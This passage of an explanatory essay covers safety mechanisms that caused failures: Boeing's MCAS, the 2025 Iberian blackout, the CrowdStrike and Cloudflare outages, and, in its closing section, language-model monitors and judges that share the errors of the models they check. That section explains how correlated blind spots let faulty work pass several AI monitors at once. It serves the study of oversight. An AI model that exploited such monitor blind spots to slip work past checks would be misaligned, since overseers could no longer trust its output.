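KNKT listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. Three concerned Boeing's assumptions and its use of a single sensor, and two concerned the missing guidance and the missing alert. The other four involved a repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor, uncertainty about whether mechanics had tested it properly, incomplete reporting after the previous flight, and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. According to Malaysiakini, one investigator said the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

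Even if that is true, the nine factors were not equally important. Better maintenance would probably have saved the Lion Air flight, but the Ethiopian aircraft had no such history of repairs. A design that compared the two sensors would have prevented both sequences of nose-down commands, whatever the mechanics and pilots had done.

The pilots' role is harder to judge. The first officer on the Lion Air flight had struggled with aircraft handling and checklists in training. In the Ethiopian case, investigators openly disagreed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report as attributing the crash to repeated MCAS commands and describing the system's activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB (2022), the American accident investigation agency, took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left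 them out. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Ethiopia attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB (2023) thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

The NTSB's criticism of the crew is reasonable, because they left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the stabiliser harder to move by hand. But Boeing's safety case for MCAS assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Within five months, two crews in different countries failed to do so, and even the crew that landed safely needed several minutes to find the solution. This is strong evidence against Boeing's assumption, even if better crews would have survived.

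### The redesign and the return of delegated work

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required simulator training. The aircraft now flies without MCAS if the sensors disagree, so regulators accept that a crew can safely finish a flight without it. This supports the view that the two aircraft that crashed would have been safer without the original version.

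The FAA approved the largest model, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Ryan reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). A 2022 law gives airlines three years to equip their existing aircraft with an additional, calculated measure of the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

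The FAA has returned some delegated work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each newly built MAX. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whether the agency or Boeing issued the certificate, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production.

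The comparison is useful evidence about the last check in the factory but weak evidence about the MCAS failure, because every MAX could match its approved design and still have the same design fault. Boeing's authority to do design certification work is part of a wider delegation, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

The FAA's processes for overseeing Boeing's production were also ineffective, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the same office opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, partly because a panel had blown off a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024.

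### Has cockpit automation made flying safer?

Airline travel has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the rate was one for every 13.7 million. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation.

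Airbus's annual accident statistics offer a closer comparison because they separate jets by generation. The newest generation has computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, including the angle of attack. Its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is a fraction of the previous generation's, even in the same years. Airbus has an interest in this result, since it pioneered the technology in airliners, and newer aircraft also differ in other ways. Airbus also counts the MAX in the older generation, so the two MCAS crashes widen the gap. But the gap was already large before 2018, and it is good evidence that well-designed automation prevents more crashes than it causes.

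The newer systems can fail in a similar way. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the aircraft down twice over the Indian Ocean, even though the aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously, but the pilots regained control within seconds and landed safely. Airbus then changed how the computers filter the data.

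## Protective disconnection in the 2025 Iberian blackout

MCAS acted on one aircraft at a time, whereas thousands of protective devices act on the same electricity grid, each protecting only its own equipment. On 28 April 2025, such devices disconnected one power plant after another, mostly in south-western Spain, because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. In about 90 seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire supply. More than 50 million people were without electricity for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

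Engineers call an automatic disconnection of this kind a trip. It protects a plant's equipment but leaves the rest of the grid to run without it, much as Wivenhoe's engineers let the river flood Brisbane to save the dam. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and presented its conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

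### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and operators have to keep the voltage close to that level.

The current in these lines switches direction and back 50 times a second. In each cycle, every coil and capacitor on the grid stores a little energy and gives it back. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in megavars, to distinguish it from the power that does useful work, which they measure in megawatts (MW). By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power can't travel far without creating large differences in voltage, so operators have to control it locally.

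A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Suppose a line produces 50 megavars whatever its load and absorbs 80 when it carries its full current. Absorption is proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current the line absorbs only 20. The line therefore lowers the grid's voltage at full current by removing a net 30 megavars, and raises it at half current by adding 30.

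Conventional power stations counteract such changes because their generators automatically absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Wind and solar plants can do this too, and in Portugal all but the smallest help to control the voltage. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant absorbed less when its output fell, even if the voltage was already too high.

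### The half-hour before the collapse

The voltage on the Spanish grid had been unusually variable since about nine that morning. Wind and solar plants, mainly in the south-west, were generating about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. Only ten conventional plants were controlling the voltage, and few of them were in that region. According to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, ten was the lowest number in 2025, and operators made more than 100 manual switching changes during the morning.

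Just after noon the grid began to oscillate. In the most familiar kind of oscillation, generators in different regions speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another, like weights joined by springs, and power surges back and forth between the regions. Operators try to damp these swings quickly.

The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds. Investigators traced it to the control electronics of a renewable plant. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe about every five seconds, a pattern engineers already knew.

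Following an agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators cut Spain's exports to France and reconnected ten transmission lines that had been out of use. Both steps reduced the load on lines already in service. In the example above, adding a second identical line halves the current in the first. The two lines then produce 100 megavars and absorb 40, so they add 60 megavars to the grid, whereas the single line removed 30.

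The voltage also dipped during the oscillations, so operators disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage. At 12:32, about 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still off. Operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand, whereas about half of those in France can connect automatically.

The steps taken to damp the oscillations therefore raised the voltage, as ENTSO-E's panel acknowledged. But the voltage stayed within the permitted range and had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, and the panel judged that the measures had damped the oscillations. EPRI rated them less highly, because the grid had almost no natural damping during the swings and a second oscillation followed the first. It suggested that starting hydroelectric plants might have worked better. That might have steadied the grid without reducing the power flowing through the lines, but doing nothing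 would also have been risky.

### How the trips spread

The table gives the main events of the last minute and a half.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW, and local networks draw about 317 MW more from the main grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
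| 12:33:16 | Trips near Badajoz cut off 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Trips in five provinces cut off 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, trips |

The first fall in output raised the voltage much as a wave of trips would have. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the loss of 500 MW from plants in fixed-proportion mode removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars when it tripped. Losing them also reduced the power flowing through the lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants.

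One plant's trip causes another if it raises the voltage to the next plant's limit. Suppose five plants trip at 418, 421, 424, 427 and 430 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 418 kV, all five trip in turn and the voltage ends at 433 kV. If each trip adds only 2 kV, the first raises the voltage to 420 kV and no other plant trips.

Each plant that disconnected to protect itself made conditions worse for the others, as banks do when they all cut lending in a recession. Voltage control should have stopped the disconnections from spreading, but Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual action was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise, and there was too little of it in the right places.

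Bialek reports that Portugal faced conditions similar to Spain's, but no generators tripped there before 12:33:18, when the collapse in Spain was already under way. Portugal operated its 400 kV grid within a tighter voltage limit and used renewable plants to control the voltage. The two grids differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either policy, but it suggests that a large share of renewable power need not lead to such a cascade.

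### Plants that disconnected too early

A plant's overvoltage relay disconnects equipment when the voltage passes a set value. Spanish rules required plants to stay connected until the grid reached 435 or 440 kV, depending on when the plant had entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. But Spain also allowed the grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the usual European upper limit is 420 kV. A plant that obeyed the rules could therefore have a margin of 5 kV or zero between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which it disconnected.

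Some plants tripped before they should have. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements. Operators of some plants had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, and some relays had no delay to let a brief spike pass.

Some relays also measured the voltage in the wrong place. The requirements apply where a plant connects to the grid, but a relay may sit behind a transformer that converts 400 kV to 220 kV. Each adjustment of the transformer's ratio typically takes 30 seconds or more. If the ratio is set to give 220 kV when the grid is at 380 kV, and the grid then rises to 425 kV, the voltage on the plant's side reaches about 246 kV, ignoring losses. That is just above Spain's 245 kV limit for the lower-voltage network, although the main grid is still 10 kV below its own limit.

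This makes it hard to judge an individual trip from the grid voltage alone. The Granada transformer tripped when the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV. Modern Power Systems reports 435.4 kV for one of the Badajoz trips, but the loss of generation may already have raised the voltage. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the next group tripped, so it is unclear whether correct relay settings alone would have stopped the cascade, though they would probably have slowed it.

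Rooftop solar also contributed to the rise in voltage. A household system has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current and switches off if the local voltage is too high. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many small systems switched off as the grid voltage rose. Homes then drew more power from the main grid, and the change in flows left some transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

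Network operators could not monitor most of these small systems in real time or control them. Local networks drew an extra 317 MW, partly because rooftop systems tripped and partly because some appliances use more power at a higher voltage. The investigators could only estimate how much each contributed.

### Load shedding against the wrong danger

Spain and Portugal had another automatic safeguard, called load shedding. When generators fail, the remaining ones slow down and the grid's frequency falls below 50 cycles a second. If it falls too far, relays disconnect pumps and then whole districts, so that demand matches the remaining supply.

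On 28 April load shedding worked as intended, but its designers had meant it mainly for power shortages. Disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and again reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Bialek says that load shedding made the overvoltage worse, but that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. Keeping every customer connected would not have solved the power shortage either, because the generators supplying them were going offline.

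The direct-current link to France, which operators had switched to a constant-power setting to damp the oscillations, kept exporting power while Spain was running short.

### What the trips protected

Without overvoltage trips, high voltage could have broken down insulation, overheated transformers and destroyed the electronic switches in inverters. A tripped plant can usually restart within hours or days, but replacing a large transformer can take many months. A grid that lost many transformers at once could be short of power for much longer than this blackout lasted.

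It is unknown how much damage there would have been if the plants had not tripped, because the trips themselves helped to create the highest voltages. According to an extract from the panel's final report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds. If more plants had stayed connected at 418 or 420 kV and continued to absorb reactive power, the voltage might never have risen so far. It is therefore more useful to compare the actual trips with trips that act later and at a higher voltage than with no protection, which would expose equipment to any surge that voltage control failed to stop.

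### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, mostly blamed the power plants. It argued that some plants had tripped incorrectly and that conventional plants had broken the rule on voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It had planned the day assuming that every plant would follow the rules. It also said that the combination of events went far beyond the usual standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component.

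Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, criticised both the grid operator for poor planning and generators for not absorbing as much reactive power as expected, pv magazine reported. The government's committee also found that plants had disconnected "in some cases in an apparently improper manner", according to Balkan Green Energy News.

Two of the largest generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which drew attention to the grid operator's role. It described overvoltage as a persistent weakness of the Spanish system and pointed out that nobody had replaced a generator that became unavailable the night before the blackout. EPRI says it does not assign blame, but the questions it chose suited its sponsors.

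The panel's evidence partly supports each side. Several conventional plants provided the expected reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time that morning. But the panel did not conclude that they had broken the rule, which set no clear speed of response and no penalty for falling short. Readings were taken every five minutes, and a plant passed if 9 of its 12 readings in an hour were satisfactory. The entire cascade could have taken place between two readings.

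Slow regulation also contributed. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants were not helping to control the voltage and was waiting for approval to change the rules. The panel concluded that many factors (at least 15, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout*) had combined to cause the blackout, and it left questions of liability to national authorities.

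In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies. It said the cases did not by themselves establish who had caused the blackout (Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*). By December it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor breaches, which carry a maximum penalty of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). It expected to finish about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

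### Staying connected through a disturbance

A ride-through requirement specifies how long equipment must stay connected at each level of abnormal voltage. Regulators have long required wind and solar plants to ride through sudden dips, because a short circuit can briefly lower the voltage over a wide area. If every plant disconnected during the dip, a small fault could cause a large loss of power. High voltage had received less attention.

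ENTSO-E guidance recommends requiring plants to stay connected during high voltage for long enough to let operators correct it, but for a short enough time to limit the strain on equipment. Plants need to endure high voltage for less time when automatic controls can correct it sooner. Operators switched Spain's reactors manually, which made longer ride-through times more necessary, although no reasonable limit would allow for an operator who needs several minutes to act.

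The panel recommended that small solar systems also be required to ride through high voltage, and that grid operators check the relay settings of larger plants. New requirements usually apply only to new equipment, so small systems already installed may need separate measures.

Other recommendations would make overvoltage less likely. The panel wanted generators to respond to the voltage instead of absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion, reactors to connect automatically, and Spain to keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV. The 420 kV maximum would leave a margin of 15 kV for a plant that must stay connected up to 435 kV. The panel also wanted emergency plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency. Its simulations indicated that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but its recommendations are voluntary.

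Spain has adopted some of these changes. On 12 June 2025 the authorities revised the voltage-control rule to let renewable plants help control voltage (PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*). Red Eléctrica began authorising plants under the new rule that October, and Bialek reports that further rules followed in 2026.

Running more conventional plants also helps control the voltage, but it is expensive. The CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, partly because the operator had relied heavily on gas plants to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The operator can therefore lose money by being cautious, which is a reason to bring renewable plants into voltage control quickly.

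Albustami and Taha propose warning operators before a cascade begins. Their software calculates whether the next trip or switching action would push the voltage at any plant's relay past its limit. In tests on simulated grids, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip. On a real grid, it would need reliable information about relay settings and voltages inside plants, which operators often lack. When that information is too poor, the software reports that it can't confirm a plant is safe.

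## Security software that disabled the systems it protected

About 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Fortune (2024), crashed on 19 July 2024 because they had all downloaded the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American company whose Falcon software watches for intruders. The crashes did not cause one another, unlike the failures in the Iberian blackout, where each plant that tripped raised the voltage for the next. Similarly, in November 2025, a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots, or automated visitors, stopped much of the traffic that the company filters and delivers for a large share of the world's websites. The disruption lasted about three hours.

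### Deep access and fast updates

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program, file and device. Malware that reaches the kernel can hide from ordinary programs or switch them off, so security companies often run part of their software there. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a kernel driver lets its Falcon software see when programs start and files change, and block harmful ones. The driver loads early during startup, before most malware can run.

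If an ordinary program makes a memory error, the operating system closes it and everything else keeps running, but the same error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. If the error is in a driver that loads early, the machine may crash at every restart before it can download a fix.

Attackers change their methods quickly, so security companies want to release new detection rules quickly. CrowdStrike distributes some of its rules as data that Falcon can read without a code change. Cloudflare rebuilds its bot file every five minutes. An expert quoted in *CrowdStrike update that caused global outage likely skipped checks* thought such frequent updates were probably why CrowdStrike had tested this one less.

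A shared update exposes computers to common-mode failure, in which they all fail at once, even if the update fails no more often than anything else. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers, and each breaks down independently on one day in a thousand. On a typical day about one is out of order, and its user moves to another desk. If the computers instead fail only because of a shared update that disables them all on one day in a thousand, the average is still one breakdown a day, but all 1,000 computers fail on the same morning.

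### The missing twenty-first value

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which Windows programs exchange data. For each event, Falcon compared a list of values with the patterns in a rule. The definition of this type of rule specified 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because the last pattern in every rule was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value.

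On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in position 21. When the next relevant event occurred, Falcon tried to read a 21st value. The code did not check the length of the list, so it read past the end into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature several times, but none of its checks could have revealed the fault.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
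|---|---|
| Twelve automated test cases | All used a wildcard in position 21 |
| Stress test | Used a rule that matched any value |
| Earlier rules in live use | All had a wildcard in position 21 |
| Validator for new rules | Assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |
| Certification of the driver for Windows | Used the rule files that existed at the time |

The validator checked new rules against the definition that contained the error, so it was not an independent check and would have approved any rule with the same problem.

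CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *How To Identify Hosts Possibly Impacted By Windows Crashes* (2024), the affected machines were online and received the file between 04:00 and 06:00 UTC. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and engineers could have withdrawn the file before it reached the rest.

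Withdrawing the file did not help computers that crashed before they could fetch the replacement. *Lesson's Learned from July 19th, 2024* (Vrdoljak and Haberny, 2025) describes the official remedy of starting each machine in a restricted mode and deleting the file by hand. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million hours. Some machines recovered by themselves after several restarts, and CrowdStrike had improved this automatic repair by 23 July. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

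The crashes disrupted airports, railways, banks, broadcasters and health services, as AllSides' *What we know about CrowdStrike's update fail that's causing global outages* (2024) reported on the day. Hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call lines failed in several American states. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its main American competitors recovered sooner, which suggests that Delta's own systems also affected how long its disruption lasted.

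### Cloudflare's bot file

Cloudflare scores each web request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. A machine-learning model calculates this score from a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software normally used about 60 features and capped the number at 200 so that it could reserve a fixed amount of memory.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, partly to improve security. The query that built the bot file then returned duplicate entries, which pushed the file past its size limit. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one could not handle an oversized file, so it failed and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked real people as bots. On the older version,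 websites that used the scores to block bots turned those people away, while websites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

The fault was hard to diagnose because engineers were updating the database gradually. Every five minutes, the system produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down too. Engineers stopped distributing the file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

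*Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, reports that the company's security controls delayed the repair by keeping staff from tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on Cloudflare's bot test, which was also down.

This account comes from the company responsible, but outside measurements are consistent with it. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the errors began at about 11:30 and came from servers failing to process requests, not from broken network connections.

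### The second outage, on 5 December

Cloudflare's next outage also began with a protective change, although that change did not directly cause the failure. Researchers had found a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and TechInformed reports that the flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10. Cloudflare's firewall needed to inspect more of each request to block attacks that exploited the flaw. Engineers raised the inspection limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and released the change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

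Cloudflare's engineers switched off an internal testing tool that couldn't handle the firewall's larger buffer size. They used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a years-old programming error. For 25 minutes, websites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. The failure affected only customers who used both the older traffic software and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, so customers without those rules stayed online.

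### What should happen when the monitor fails

When its checks stop working, a fail-closed system blocks everything and a fail-open system lets everything through. Failing closed is safer when one wrongly admitted visitor could do great harm, as with a bank vault in a power cut. Failing open is safer when blocking everyone would do more harm than letting the wrong person in, as with a fire exit.

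Cloudflare decided that its bot detection should have failed open, letting traffic through without bot scores. Some bots would have got through during the three hours without scores, but most websites would have preferred that to being offline. The company's login service for private applications also stopped working on 18 November, but failing open there would have let anyone in. Because it failed closed, no one who failed to log in reached the application behind it.

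An attacker who knows that a check fails open may try to break it on purpose. Cloudflare's preferred solution, which it calls failing "stale", reduces this risk by keeping the last working file when a new one is unusable. On 18 November this would have left Cloudflare with a bot file a few minutes old. Falcon could also have kept its previous rules if it had rejected the faulty file instead of crashing.

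During a Cloudflare outage, customers without a planned fallback may improvise one. Sending traffic around Cloudflare can bring a website back, but it also removes Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

### How long an update should wait

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update but delays good updates for most machines. Suppose a company protects a million machines, and one update in a thousand crashes every machine that receives it. If the company sends each update to 1 per cent of machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, it avoids 990,000 crashes when an update is bad, or 990 per update on average. But 990,000 machines get every good update an hour later.

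If attackers break into one unprotected machine in 100,000 each hour, the delay allows about 10 break-ins per update, and waiting is better unless a break-in is roughly a hundred times as harmful as a crash. If a fast-spreading attack reaches one machine in a thousand each hour, the delay allows 990 break-ins, and immediate release is better if a break-in does more harm than a crash. A company may therefore reasonably release an urgent rule faster than a routine one.

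This choice became more pressing in 2026, as AI tools found software flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, said that emergency fixes often went into core systems within hours and without full testing. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed that year. Most fixes could probably have waited for more testing, but defenders don't always know in advance which ones.

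American officials linked a series of outages that November to maintenance and rushed fixes, but the evidence is incomplete. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, as saying "no one has fully explained anything". One outage, which grounded flights across the United States, began when workers replaced old copper cables with optical fibre.

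### What the companies changed

Within weeks of the crash, CrowdStrike made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it and began to test every new rule. It now releases rules to successively larger groups of machines, pausing after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them. The length check prevents a repeat of this crash, and staged release should also limit the damage from unforeseen faults.

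Microsoft announced a recovery tool in November 2024 that lets a Windows computer download a fix even when it can't start normally. It also began requiring security companies to release updates gradually, and in 2025 it started trials of security software that runs outside the kernel, so that the computer keeps running if the software crashes. Security software loses information and control when it moves out of the kernel, so Windows has to supply them. CrowdStrike said in its 2024 analysis that this would take significant further work.

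Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the company had finished the work it planned after its two outages. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Engineers also have backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April. AI models check all new code against the company's engineering rules, which adds another monitor that all teams share.

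Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because staged release works best against faults that cause errors as soon as they reach live traffic, as both of these did. There is little evidence yet from real failures. In November 2026, one Cloudflare fault disrupted sites in seven Indian cities (tracking site outages.live, *Network disruption across multiple colocations in India*, 2026), and another affected its customer dashboard but not the delivery of stored web pages (outages.live, *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues*, 2026). Both faults had limited effects, but nothing indicates that the new procedures were the reason.

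Even a long period without another failure would be weak evidence that CrowdStrike's new checks work. The closest earlier case was in 2010, when a faulty update from the antivirus company McAfee stalled hundreds of thousands of computers. If such failures are that rare, customers should expect two years without one whether or not the checks work.

### Two Microsoft failures in 2026

Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, had a similar but much milder problem in August 2026. A faulty update made its scans crash, and SC Media reported that Microsoft fixed the problem with another update. CyberInsider reported that Defender's continuous protection may have stayed active, and users could keep working. This kind of failure is easier to overlook because the computer remains usable, though less protected.

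The Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November was much larger, but it was amplified by the automatic system that moves traffic away from failed servers, not by security software. Suppose ten servers each carry 80 units of traffic and can handle 100. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each, which is within their capacity. But if a hidden defect makes servers freeze at 85, moving the failed server's traffic to the other nine freezes them all.

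An update in July had left a dormant defect in Microsoft's servers. On 12 November, some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the rest, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) says that this combination would normally have caused no disruption. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each failure sent traffic to the next healthy server, and that more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Without these transfers, the first failures would still have cut off some users, but fewer servers would probably have failed.

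A staged release would probably not have caught this defect. The July update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on servers with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. By November, Microsoft could not quickly reverse a change that old with its usual methods, so engineers had to write a new update during the outage.

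## AI monitors that share the errors of the models they check

Cloudflare now uses AI models to check all its new code, and many other organisations have one language model check the work of another. These monitors read far more than people can and catch many faults. But different language models often make the same mistakes, so several monitors may approve the same faulty work, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Some monitors also reject a large share of correct work.

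### Grading, filtering and supervising

In AI research, a judge is a language model that assesses other models' answers. Developers use judges to score new models on questions with no single correct wording, which a simple marking program can't handle. They also use judges in training, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the developer adjusts a model to write more answers like it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) explains that developers often keep only the examples on which enough judges agree. If the judges share a mistake, examples containing it pass this filter, and the next model may learn it.

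Other monitors check finished work, such as computer code, online posts or reports on whether a company has followed its rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these monitors as necessary because AI systems produce work much faster than people can check it.

### Three monitors with a common blind spot

Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of faults. A company adds two more with the same miss rate, and an alarm from any one of them stops the work. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

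Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults lie in a blind spot common to all three monitors. Each monitor still misses 10 per cent of faults overall, so it misses about 5.3 per cent of those outside the blind spot. All three miss every fault in the blind spot but rarely miss the same fault outside it, so about 5 per cent of faults go undetected, fifty times as many as before.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all, per 10,000 faults: independent errors | Missed by all, per 10,000 faults: common blind spot |
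|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 |

Testing each monitor separately would give a miss rate of 10 per cent in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the company has to compare which faults each monitor misses.

Even with their shared blind spot, three monitors miss only half as many faults as one. They do harm if the company relies on the 0.1 per cent figure and gives up a better safeguard. For example, if human reviewers had been missing 3 per cent of faults and the company replaced them with the three monitors, more faults would get through.

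The result also depends on how the company combines the verdicts. If it requires alarms from at least two of the three monitors, the panel misses 2.8 per cent of faults when the monitors' errors are independent and about 5.8 per cent when they share the blind spot. Most research on panels of judges uses this kind of majority vote.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. The data came from two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm with 71 models and 14,042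 questions.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, the models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Results in *ADAGE* (2026) suggest that the problem extends beyond English. On a similar measure, models that misunderstood Arabic, Japanese or Amharic proverbs chose the same wrong answer 53 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

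Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. A question can have one tempting wrong answer that would also mislead people. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. This affects accurate models most because they make few real errors.

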